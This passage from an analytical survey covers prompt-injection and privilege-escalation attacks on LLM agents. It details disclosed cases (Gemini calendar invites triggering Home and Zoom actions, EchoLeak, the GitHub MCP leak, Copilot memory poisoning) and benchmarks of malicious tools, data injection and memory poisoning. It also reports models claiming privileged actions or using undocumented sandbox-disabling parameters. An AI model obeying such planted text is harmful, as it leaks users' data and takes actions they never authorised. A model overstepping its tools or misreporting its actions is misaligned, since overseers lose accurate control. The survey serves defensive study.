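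Gemini used a central model, the orchestrator, to plan tasks and call specialist agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. Google let only the orchestrator start another agent and kept each specialist's context private. But the specialists' output went back to the orchestrator, and the Calendar agent's output included event titles, which the sender of an invitation can write.

The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The Calendar agent returned the malicious invitation's title, which contained an instruction for the orchestrator to wait for an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", and then use the Home agent. When the user thanked Gemini, it turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation.

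On Android phones, a similar attack used Gemini's Utilities agent to open other apps. One version opened Zoom and streamed the user's video to the attacker's meeting. Another opened a web page on the attacker's server, which could reveal the user's location. *The Promptware Kill Chain* later found no reconnaissance or command-and-control stage in the video attack, but it found limited persistence because the invitation stayed in the calendar and could take effect again when the user asked about events.

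Neither of Google's limits stopped the attack, because the orchestrator itself started the second agent. The delay also made the call look like a response to the user, and it would complicate the method in *CausalArmor*. If the user's thanks counted as part of the request, removing either the thanks or the invitation might prevent the call, so both could get high scores.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a statement that June, Google said it had added classifiers to detect injected prompts, confirmations for sensitive actions and stricter handling of web addresses. It said it had tested these measures internally and deployed them to all users before the research became public. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of working attacks.

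Those videos show that the attacks were possible, but the researchers did not report how often they succeeded. The attacker also needed the victim's email address and a way to get the invitation into the calendar, which depended on the victim's settings. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the analysed threats as high to critical risk and estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

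### False facts instead of orders

In the attacks so far, the model has mistaken planted text for an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) that an attack can work without a planted instruction. In agent data injection, the attacker falsifies a fact that the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment. The agent continues with the user's task but takes the wrong action.

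An email contains both kinds of data. The mail service supplies the sender's address, which the agent normally has reason to trust, while the sender can write anything in the body. Choi and colleagues call these trusted data (D_T) and untrusted data (D_U). If I is the agent's instructions and D_A is text the attacker adds to the untrusted data, the two attacks have these effects:

```
Instruction injection:
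LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I + D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Agent data injection:
LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))
```

In both cases the attacker writes only in the untrusted data. The model then behaves almost as if that text were part of its instructions (instruction injection) or came from a trusted tool (data injection).

The attack exploits the punctuation and labels that separate one piece of data from another. The attacker writes text that resembles the start of a new record, so an email body can appear to contain a second email from a trusted sender. An ordinary parser follows strict rules and would treat the imitation as plain text, but a language model may accept it as a real record even when the punctuation is wrong.

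The researchers built three attacks on real agents:

- A product review led a browser agent to click "Buy Now" while it was summarising reviews. The agent's software gave the model a numbered list of page elements, and the review imitated a harmless button with the number of the purchase button. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- A GitHub comment imitated one from a project maintainer. A developer had asked a coding agent to apply the maintainer's fix, and the agent ran the attacker's command instead.
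- A pull request, which proposes changes to a project's code, contained a false record of a code check. The agent accepted the record, skipped the real check and merged malicious code.

Both coding attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked for approval before running commands, but they repeated the false facts in their explanations, so a user could easily approve the action. Claude in Chrome also asked before clicking, but did not identify the element it would click. The click attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser because the browser used random element identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

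Choi and colleagues also tested six models outside full agents by asking questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web-page data. These tests measured how often the models misread data, not how often they made unwanted tool calls.

To test full agents, the researchers added 108 data-injection attacks to AgentDojo. Of these, 49.1% succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction-injection attacks. Some successes were false answers, such as a wrong total calculated from a list containing an invented transaction, so 49.1% is not an escalation rate either. The comparison still shows that resistance to injected instructions offers little protection against injected data.

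Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier added to look for injected instructions, detected none of the 108 attacks. A second added defence, a model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, allowed 94 of them. It sent the other 14 for human review, but gave the right reason in only one case. Its mistakes are understandable, because applying a fix does match the user's request if the maintainer really wrote the fix.

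Only the strictest version of CaMeL, which tracked where data came from, stopped every attack, but it reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 86.5% to 36.5%. Adding unguessable random tags to field names reduced the attack success rate to 28.7% while keeping task completion at 83.3%.

The attacker must know how the agent formats its data. Choi and colleagues recovered some formats by inspecting software on their own machines. Others existed only on the provider's servers, so the researchers had to extract them from the models, which is harder and may fail. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports. Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that all three had confirmed the attack was valid but that his team had not heard of any fix. The outlet found no public report of the attack being used outside research.

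These attacks can still meet the definition of escalation, since the reviews agent had no authority to buy anything. The pull request case is harder to judge because the user asked the agent to merge that pull request if it passed review. The call and its arguments were expected, but the condition for making the call was never met. The authorised set therefore has to include such conditions, and a check can fail if it relies on the agent to report whether they were met.

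### Agents that exceed their scope without an attacker

An agent can also overstep its limits without reading any planted text. Alam, Ahad and colleagues studied what they call implicit privilege escalation in *HALLPERM*, a paper presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They gave 16 models six tools that accepted more parameters than their documentation listed. For example, a code-running tool was documented as taking only the code to run, but it also accepted a setting that turned off the sandbox limiting what that code could reach.

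Five of the six tools had risky hidden parameters. The models used a hidden parameter in 0.78% of 768 cases, or about six times. But in 65.95% of cases, the models claimed or implied in their text that they were taking a privileged action, such as running code outside the sandbox. In one example, the model made this claim but passed only the documented parameter, so the code would have run inside the sandbox.

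The tasks encouraged this behaviour. The user in that example explicitly asked the agent to run the code outside the sandbox, and one of the study's two system prompts told agents to try even when the documented parameters did not cover the task. The other prompt, which prohibited undocumented parameters, reduced their use from 0.93% to 0.60%, but the share of unsafe claims rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%. The high rate of unsafe claims is therefore evidence about the text models produce under pressure, not about how often they exceed their permissions.

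These cases are not escalation because they involved no attacker's text, but they show why injection tests need a comparison without an attack. Rashidi ran all 20 scenarios without injected text and saw no calls to the attacker's targets, which makes it more likely that the injections caused the later calls. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake an agent's own overreach for a successful attack.

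### Agents that act without a request

Proactive agents create a different problem because they decide when to help without waiting for a request each time. If an assistant offers to arrange a trip after noticing a gap in someone's calendar, the user has not specified which hotels or dates are acceptable. The authorised set then has to come from standing permissions and what the assistant knows about the user. *CausalArmor*'s comparison is also harder to apply without a specific request whose influence it can measure.

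*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could exploit this discretion. The company controlled only the content about its own product and could not see the user's data, change the public facts about the product or give the agent new permissions. In that content, the company asked the agent to favour the product, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with next steps. The company did not have to know those needs, because the agent could look them up in the user's notes or memory.

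The experiments used GPT-5 as the assistant, six models as simulated users, and three proactive-agent environments. In each test, the simulated user chose between three options. The company's product always met the user's core requirements but was sometimes weaker or more expensive than the alternatives. Compared with neutral content, the planted content raised the share of simulated users who chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The share rose with every combination of environment and user model, though real people may respond differently.

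The experiment does not show cross-capability escalation. The agent made a recommendation and offered future help, but took no outside action, and the company received none of the user's private data. If the agent later bought the product with the user's approval, the purchase would normally count as authorised, even though the company's planted instructions had led to it. A confirmation prompt would offer little protection, because the company had already influenced the user's decision.

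## From one tool to another: chains that no single call reveals

The inbox assistant's two extra calls, the file search and the email to a stranger, amounted to exfiltration only in combination. Each would look ordinary in a log, because the owner searches her files every day and often emails documents to people outside her company.

A careful reviewer might question the unfamiliar address, although new contacts write to the owner all the time. Someone who checks each call separately would miss the stronger evidence, which lies outside the mail call. The text in the message came from a private file, and the request to send it came from an outsider's email.

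### Computing what a set of tools can reach

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a way to calculate what a set of tools makes possible in combination. It uses rules of the form (S, T), meaning that a system with everything in S can obtain everything in T. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and satisfies every rule. To find it, start with A and apply the rules until nothing new appears:

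```
C_0     = A
C_(i+1) = C_i, plus every T whose rule (S, T) has all of S in C_i
```

The starting set is unsafe if its closure contains anything from a forbidden set F.

For the inbox assistant, take three tools (read mail, search files and send mail) and two rules:

```
{read, search}   → {contract}
{contract, send} → {leak}
```

Here "contract" means that the contract is in the context at the attacker's request. The first rule holds because anyone who can email the owner can plant a request for a search. "Leak" means that the attacker receives the contract, and it is the only forbidden outcome. The calculation takes two steps:

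```
C_0 = {read, search, send}
C_1 = {read, search, send, contract}
C_2 = {read, search, send, contract, leak}
C_3 = C_2
```

The three tools are therefore unsafe together. Without the mail-sending tool, the closure stops at {read, search, contract}. If either of the other two is missing, no rule applies. Every pair is safe under these rules, so a reviewer who approved the tools one or two at a time would miss the problem.

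Now add a fourth tool that fetches web pages. A page can contain planted instructions, and a web address can carry data out, so the tool needs two more rules:

```
{fetch, search}   → {contract}
{contract, fetch} → {leak}
```

If the set starts with only {fetch, search}, the first step adds "contract" and the second adds "leak". The assistant no longer needs a mailbox to leak the contract, because it can do so with two tools that many people would call read-only.

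*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), which connects the same definitions to a rule language for databases, states that every subset of a safe set of tools is also safe. Removing a tool from a safe set therefore requires no new check, but adding one does.

The answer can be wrong if the rules are incomplete. The rules above count only the contract as a loss, but if the morning's emails are also private, reading and sending mail are enough to leak them. The method also assumes that the model always obeys the attacker, so it shows which attacks are possible, not how likely they are. It ignores tool arguments unless someone adds them, so a mail tool that can write only to the owner would need its own entry.

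Spera's main theorem uses an even smaller example. One agent has capability u1, another has u2, and a single rule says that u1 and u2 together produce the forbidden f. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can reach f. This cannot happen if every rule has just one precondition, because the combined system can then reach only what one of the agents could already reach. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. The claimed contribution is applying the mathematics to AI agents. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods.

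Of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that depended on several earlier capabilities together. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common but does not measure how common dangerous ones are.

One of the paper's complexity results appears to be wrong. Spera calls an unsafe set minimal if removing any member makes it safe, and claims that checking whether a given set is minimal is coNP-complete, which would make the check impractical for large sets. But the check only requires computing one closure for the whole set and one for each set left by removing a single member, and Spera's own algorithm computes a closure in linear time. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take a very long time, because there may be exponentially many of them.

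### Capability injection

A companion paper turns the closure into a definition of an attack. Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, says that a capability-injection attack tries to introduce a tool call (S′, T′) into a live session such that:

```
S′ ⊆ cl(A)   and   T′ ∩ F ≠ ∅
```

The definition applies when the system can already obtain everything the call needs and the call produces something forbidden. The attacker does not have to break a password or any other control. Spera's attacker is a customer talking to a service agent, but the definition also covers an attack through a planted email.

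Suppose the inbox assistant's designer wrote the first rule but forgot the second. The closure would stop at "contract", and the assistant would pass its safety check. The attacker's email would then supply the missing step, a mail call whose preconditions are already met.

Spera argues that a gate could block all single-step attacks of this kind, however the attacker words them, by checking what each proposed call would produce. This works only if the gate can correctly predict what a call will produce, which depends on the call's arguments as well as the tool.

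The paper's own example shows how easily a check done by hand can fail. The paper describes three agents at a telecoms help desk as individually safe. But under its listed rules, an agent that can classify a request and look up a customer can also read billing and payment records, and being able to read both permits a forbidden bulk export. All three agents can classify requests and look up customers from the start, so each is unsafe on its own.

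### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's 2025 article *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. This test needs no calculation. In closure terms, it is one rule with three preconditions, and removing any one of them should prevent the theft. The later Agents Rule of Two turned this idea into a design limit.

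The trifecta does not guarantee theft. The model may ignore the planted text, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Rashidi's tests, or the harness may block the recipient. The outgoing channel may reach only people already allowed to see the data.

To steal private data through planted text, an attacker needs text that the model reads, data worth taking and a way to get it out. All three features are necessary in this broad sense, but a designer who looks for three separate tools may not recognise them. A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content. The way out may be a web request or, as in the spreadsheet attack on a Mac, a formatting code that the Terminal program acts on. Untrusted content may also arrive in a tool's description before the agent has read any document.

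Other kinds of harm do not require the trifecta. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files does not need to receive any data, so an agent that passes Willison's test may still be open to escalation.

### Two disclosed attacks

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats. The attacker sent an email that the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's retrieval system could place the email in the context alongside internal company material.

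The planted text then led Copilot to put sensitive information into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information out. The attack potentially exposed anything Copilot had retrieved for that employee. It got past both a classifier for injected instructions and Microsoft's restrictions on external links. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

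EchoLeak had all three parts of the trifecta, but Copilot never called a tool for sending messages. The software that displayed Copilot's reply sent the data, so a monitor that watched only for outgoing tool calls would have had nothing to block.

The GitHub case, which the security company Invariant Labs published in May 2025, used ordinary tool calls. An attacker opened an issue in a public repository, and the owner asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent had access to GitHub through an MCP server whose credentials also covered the owner's private repositories. The issue's text led the agent to read those repositories and publish information from them in a pull request on the public one, where the attacker could read it. The demonstration exposed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move abroad.

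A single MCP server provided the whole trifecta here. It returned the attacker's issue, gave access to the private repositories and published the pull request. A developer might want any of these operations. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the server's code was not at fault. It recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session and monitoring the flow of data between tools. The demonstration used Claude Desktop, which requires approval for each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to allow every call.

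### Malicious tools that attach to useful ones

In both of those attacks, the tools were benign and the attacker supplied only content. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues for the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, studies attacks in which the attacker supplies a tool. Developers often import tools in bundles from public collections, including those for LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents. The researchers assumed that one malicious tool had entered the agent's pool this way, and they named the resulting attack Cross-Tool Harvesting and Polluting (XTHP).

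The attacker first has to get the agent to call the malicious tool. An agent chooses tools largely by their descriptions, so the attacker describes the tool as a helper for a popular one. For example, a Yahoo Finance news tool requires a stock ticker, so the researchers offered a tool that converted company names into tickers. The agent called it just before the news tool, although its model, GPT-4o-mini, could already supply the tickers. The researchers described other malicious tools as preparing a search query in the required format or validating another tool's output.

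If a legitimate tool already does the same job, the attacker can rewrite the malicious tool's description to match the model's preferences. In one test, Qwen2.5 chose a malicious search tool advertised as fast over Google Search for all 30 queries. The attacker can also load the description from a remote server when the agent starts, so a developer who inspects the code beforehand may see only harmless text.

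Once the malicious tool is part of the workflow, it can collect data. The two frameworks do not let one tool read another's results directly, but the malicious tool can list the target data as an argument, and the model fills it in. One of the researchers' tools was described as checking a location that the user had entered, but it also had an argument for the user's current address. If the address was in the context, the model supplied it. The tool could then send it to the attacker's server, much as a legitimate online tool contacts its own server.

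Polluting means corrupting what other tools receive or return. A tool that runs before a YouTube search can replace the search terms, for example by turning a neutral query about a political candidate into a search for scandals. A tool that runs after a financial service can change its figures, and one of the researchers' tools raised the reported stock prices by 10%. In another run, a request for Netflix's share price went to the finance tool with Nike's ticker.

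The researchers built a scanner, Chord, that writes a malicious companion for a given tool and tries it on a live test agent. They collected 281 tools and tested the 66 that they could set up without payment or complicated preparation. Chord inserted a malicious tool into the workflow of 50 (75%), harvested data in 48 (72%) and polluted results in 45 (68%). These percentages are all shares of the 66 tested tools, although the paper's introduction describes the last two as shares of the 50 hijacked tools.

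These figures count a tool if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, with the malicious tool either before or after it, so they are not success rates per attempt. When the researchers compared models on the LangChain tools, hijacking with GPT-4o succeeded 75.2% of the time when the malicious tool came before the target and 42.4% when it came after. With Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model, the rates were 25.9% and 13.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to weaker reasoning, since Llama-4-Scout often misunderstood the order of the tools or produced invalid calls. Its lower rates are therefore little evidence of resistance to attack.

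In this study, a tool is "vulnerable" if a malicious tool could attach itself to it. A vulnerable tool does not necessarily contain a fault. The researchers wrote all the malicious tools, so the results do not show how many such tools are in circulation.

Harvesting fits the definition of escalation better than hijacking does. A developer who installed a location checker arguably authorised the agent to call it, but not to give it the user's home address when the task did not need the address. A permission system that approves whole tools would allow both the call and the disclosure.

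Filters for injected instructions also have little to detect, because the malicious description looks relevant to the task. On a sample of ten tools, harvesting from the earlier position succeeded 49.4% of the time without an added defence and between 50.0% and 59.0% of the time with each of four existing defences.

### Orders in tool descriptions and results

A malicious tool can also contain direct instructions to the agent. MCP makes this easier because the harness copies the names and descriptions of a server's tools into the model's system instructions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents connected to malicious MCP servers. It combines 65 user tasks, six attacker goals and 405 attack tools into 2,000 test cases. The tools really run, and for each case the researchers inspect the workspace to check whether the attacker's goal was reached, for instance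 whether a file has changed.

The 12 attack types are five single attacks and seven combinations. The table gives the mean attack success rate over ten models. Its last column, inferred from the attack definitions, marks the attacks that lead the agent from the source of the malicious text to a different tool.

| Attack type | What the attacker does | Mean ASR | Leads to another tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
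| Prompt injection | Puts an order in a tool's description | 20.2% | Yes |
| Out-of-scope parameter | Makes a tool request information it does not need | 76.5% | No |
| User impersonation | Makes a tool's result imitate a message from the user | 45.7% | Yes |
| False error | Returns an error that supposedly requires another action | 39.2% | Yes |
| Retrieval injection | Poisons data that an honest tool returns | 20.0% | Yes |
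| Prompt injection with user impersonation | Puts orders in the description and the result | 56.1% | Yes |
| Prompt injection with false error | Puts an order in the description and a false error in the result | 52.9% | Yes |
| Name collision with false error | Imitates a trusted tool's name, then returns a false error | 14.6% | Yes |
| Preference manipulation with false error | Promotes the tool in its description, then returns a false error | 30.4% | Yes |
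| Preference manipulation with user impersonation | Promotes the tool, then imitates the user | 32.4% | Yes |
| Preference manipulation with out-of-scope parameter | Promotes the tool, then requests unneeded information | 42.5% | No |
| Tool transfer with out-of-scope parameter | Claims that another tool has replaced this one, and that tool requests the information | 53.8% | Yes |

Tool transfer is the clearest example of a chain. The first tool only redirects the agent to the second, which carries out the attack. Someone who inspected either tool alone could miss how they work together. The attack succeeded in 75% of cases with GPT-5 and 87.5% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

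But the information requested may have been minor. The benchmark's example of an out-of-scope parameter is the name of the underlying model. An agent that gives this to a tool might still refuse to hand over a contract, so the high rates for parameter attacks are weak evidence that attackers could steal sensitive files.

For some models, compliance depended heavily on where the order appeared. GPT-5 obeyed only 0.3% of the fake user messages in tool results and 1.3% of the false errors, but 48.9% of the orders in tool descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar gap between descriptions (52.5%) and fake user messages (7.5%). The instruction hierarchy may explain this, because a model trained to distrust tool results could still trust a description that the harness has placed among the system instructions.

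GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with 2.6% for descriptions and 91.8% for fake user messages. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only the description attacks ran alongside legitimate tools. Still, we can infer little about a model's resistance to malicious tool descriptions from its resistance to malicious email.

The overall mean of 40.35% gives each of the 12 attack types equal weight. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average of any model, at 60.9%. The peak of 75.83% given in the paper's introduction does not match the published results. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures are not estimates of the rates for current models.

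Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they use tools and follow instructions better. GPT-5 is an exception. It completed 84.3% of user tasks under attack, the second-highest share, but its average attack success rate was 37.2%, below the mean.

### Harmless-looking requests from a hostile user

A chain of tool calls can also cause harm without any planted text. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks in which the user is the attacker and makes a series of reasonable requests. The resulting tool calls cause harm only in combination.

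In their main example, the user first asks the agent to compress an important patent document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy. Finally, the user says that disk space is low and asks the agent to delete all ZIP files, which people often treat as temporary. This last call destroys the only remaining copy, but no one could tell that without knowing about the first two calls.

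The researchers used GPT-4.1 to plan chains of two to six tool calls and checked that each call worked in a simulated environment. Another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote plausible user requests to accompany the chains. This produced 483 test cases in settings such as banking, travel and office work. The researchers report attack success rates above 90% for most of the eight models tested, including GPT-4.1 as an agent.

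The researchers supplied the earlier requests and calls as a finished conversation. The agent had to take only the last step, and had up to three turns to do so. An attacking model adjusted its requests to the agent's replies, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the goal had been reached. The rates therefore measure how often an agent completes a chain that it appears to have started already. They don't measure whether it would have refused an earlier request.

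In these cases the user asks for every call and no outsider's text causes any of them, so they are not cross-capability escalation, and their success rates should not be added to those for indirect injection. They are relevant because they expose the same weakness in checks that look at one call at a time. A prompt telling GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call against the full conversation cut the success rate by up to 28.8%, but at least 58.6% of the attacks still worked.

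## From writing to later control: settings, memory and skills

A chain of tool calls can also span several sessions if the agent stores something in one and reads it back in another. Suppose the attacker's email instead asks any software handling the mailbox to remember that the owner keeps backup copies of her supplier contracts at an outside address. The inbox assistant saves this as a note with its memory tool, then writes its summary. Nothing leaves the mailbox that day. Three weeks later, the owner asks the assistant to email a signed contract to her lawyer. The harness loads the note along with her real preferences, and the assistant sends the contract to both the lawyer and the outside address.

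The attack has five stages:

1. **Injection.** The assistant reads the attacker's email while working on the owner's request.
2. **Write.** The assistant saves the attacker's claim to its memory.
3. **Dormancy.** The note has no effect during sessions about other subjects.
4. **Reload.** The owner mentions a contract, and the harness adds the note to the context.
5. **Effect.** The assistant acts on the note with a different tool.

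The assistant needed only permission to store text to write the note. Once the harness loads that text as one of the owner's preferences, it can influence how the assistant uses every tool it has. The text's power depends on what reads it. A model treats a memory as a fact about its user and a skill as instructions for a kind of task, but it can still decline to act on either. A harness applies a settings file without going through the model, so the model's resistance to injection no longer helps. Some harnesses also return a stored task or goal to the model as a user message, which gives the stored text the user's authority.

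Coding agents are especially exposed because they write files in project folders, which may hold settings as well as code. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem because its statistics were stored in the same directory as the bills. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could turn the coding assistant's permission to write files into the ability to run code on a developer's machine (CVE-2025-53773). He reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August security update.

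### Why a later check may find no trace

Someone who reviews the email to the lawyer sees a request from the owner, a note about her habits and a tool call that fits both. The attacker's email is no longer in the context. Removing the note and running the task again would show that the note caused the extra copy, but not who wrote the note. The reviewer would need a record of the session in which it was written to find that out.

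The automatic check in *CausalArmor* does not score trusted context, so it would also miss the note if the harness places memories among the system instructions. A stored rule can also get past defences that restrict untrusted sources, so Chang and colleagues conclude that agents with memory need controls on writing to memory and on reusing stored state.

The note also corrupts the evidence of what the owner has authorised. A permission check might reasonably treat her standing preferences as authorisation, and the note looks like one of them. It is similarly hard to judge whether she authorised saving the note in the first place. She asked only for a summary, but people who use a memory feature generally expect the assistant to save useful facts without a specific request.

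In some systems, a separate program such as Mem0, rather than the assistant, selects what to keep from the conversation and writes it to memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Memory* that this program may run after the assistant has processed the malicious content, which is too late for a defence that operates during the conversation. Monitoring the assistant's tool calls would not reveal the memory write.

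### A poisoned memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Rehberger demonstrated all five stages on Microsoft 365 Copilot and described them in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of a conference talk. This is the Albert Einstein document attack that Chang and colleagues classified. Copilot stored an instruction about passwords and codes. When the user typed a password or code into a later conversation, Copilot displayed a web page that requested a file from Rehberger's server, with the secret in the file's address. The instruction stayed in effect until someone removed it from memory.

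Copilot showed a small "Memory updated" notice under the user's message. But Microsoft had turned memory on by default for organisations, and according to its documentation in April 2026, memory actions left no entries in the audit log. An administrator investigating a leak could not have used that log to find out when the memory changed. Injected text could also delete memories, so an attacker might have removed the evidence the same way.

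Rehberger reported the memory attacks in October 2025 and demonstrated the persistent leak to Microsoft that November. Microsoft reported the memory flaws as fixed in December 2025 and closed the route that carried the data out on 5 March 2026. Rehberger suspects the memory fix is additional model training and content filtering, which would make the attack harder but not impossible. He recommends that an assistant ask before saving a memory, unless the user's own message clearly asked it to.

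The severity ratings for CVE-2026-24299 reflect little of the attack's persistence. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), the security firm's entry for the vulnerability, lists a medium score of 5.3 out of 10 alongside Microsoft's own rating of critical. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, although the attack changed what Copilot remembered. This may be because the entry covers only the data leak. The entry lists no known exploitation.

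### Writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues break a memory attack into parts that can be measured separately. M is the memory store, and U is the user's input in the first session, including any document the user attaches. The memory writer W adds to the store:

```
M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)
```

In a later session the user enters U′. The retrieval function R selects relevant memories, and the model G produces the response y:

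```
y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))
```

The attacker controls only the document inside U. For the attack to work, W must store the false memory, R must select it and G must act on it. The chance of success in one later session is therefore a product:

```
P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)
```

With invented values of 90%, 50% and 60%, the product is 27%. But the attack has another chance to succeed in every session where the stored memory is relevant. If ten such sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 87%. Real sessions are not independent, since the same model reads the same note each time, but a low success rate per session can still understate the risk from a memory that nobody removes.

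The researchers tested the writing stage with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Some memories would bias the assistant's advice, for instance towards a brand of drink. Others would affect its actions, such as by claiming that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories aimed at actions.

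The researchers tested retrieval and use separately because a model that rarely stored the false memories would otherwise have produced too few cases to study. They used 400 of the false memories in new conversations that did not contain the original document. When the assistant retrieved a poisoned memory in an agent task, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The paper's introduction calls this range a retrieval rate, which is a different measure. For a model like Sonnet, such a figure shows what might happen after a successful write, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed from start to finish.

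In end-to-end results for systems with an external memory manager, the attacker's intended behaviour appeared in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational tests. It appeared in up to 66% of agent tasks closely related to the false memory.

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that closely resembles the inbox example. Their simulated assistant could read, send, reply to and forward email. An attacker's message planted a memory meant to make the assistant email the user's message to the attacker when the user discussed finance, health, tax, legal matters or identity documents. They counted an attack as successful only if the email contained all the personal information in the user's message.

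With 100 harmless sessions between the write and the trigger, the attack's highest success rates across four memory designs were 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini. An automated search refined the email for each combination of topic, memory design and defence, and the attacker knew the system prompt and the tools. The researchers therefore treat these results as an upper bound, although they argue that an attacker could approach it by building a copy of a public assistant. The four defences they tested reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, but how much they impaired ordinary tasks varied widely.

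Das and colleagues planted something close to a standing order in memory, while Pulipaka and colleagues planted false facts about the user. A filter that searches memories for commands might find the order, but would be less likely to reject a false but plausible preference.

### Long attacks in AgentLAB

Memory is one of several ways to spread an attack over time. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, compared five long attacks using 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. A hostile user launches two of them:

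- In intent hijacking, the user builds up a false justification over several messages. In one example, a supposed auditor leads an email agent towards deleting messages across a whole organisation.
- In tool chaining, the user requests a series of harmless-looking calls that cause harm together, as in *STAC*.

An outsider plants the other three in content that the agent reads:

- In objective drifting, repeated suggestions change the agent's priorities. A shopping agent with orders to save money chose a $49.99 shirt instead of one for $13.71.
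- In task injection, planted text leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through a plausible intermediate step, such as a search of the user's mail.
- In memory poisoning, planted text becomes a false memory that makes the agent less cautious later.

The table gives the attack success rate as a share of the test cases of each type.

| Model | Intent hijacking (user) | Tool chaining (user) | Objective drifting (content) | Task injection (content) | Memory poisoning (content) |
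|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

The overall averages in the paper combine both kinds of attacker, so they don't measure indirect injection alone. The average for GPT-5.1 also appears to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues report 69.9%, but the model's five rates average 60.2%. The averages for the other five models match their rates.

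Claude resisted every task injection but failed in 38.8% of the memory cases. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Still, a model's score on immediate injections can be a poor predictor of how it behaves with poisoned memories.

The memory test also differs from the inbox example in that the false memories weakened the agent's judgement about an action the user had requested, rather than introducing a new one. The attacker's text, limited to 15 words per memory, appeared in an email, a code comment or a product description and imitated a user preference. Later, the agent received a risky request that it would normally refuse or handle with care. In one case, the user asked it to tweet each line of a file, one of which contained a social security number. The false memories suggested that the user often automated uploads, and the agent posted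 everything.

Spreading an injection over several steps made it more effective against some models. GPT-5.1 followed a single emphatic instruction in 2.08% of cases and the gradual version in 21.5%. For GPT-4o the rates were 62.5% and 79.9%, and for Claude both were zero. In the gradual version, the attacker could observe the agent's tool calls and reasoning and revise the planted text. Someone who sends a single email usually cannot do this.

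Jiang and colleagues also tried a classifier that scans tool results for malicious instructions. It cut the average success rate across the six models from 54% to 12% for task injection, but only from 51% to 38% for memory poisoning. This is consistent with the idea that a false preference looks less like an attack than an order does, both when the agent first reads it and when the agent later retrieves it from memory.

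### Skills that pass files to later sessions

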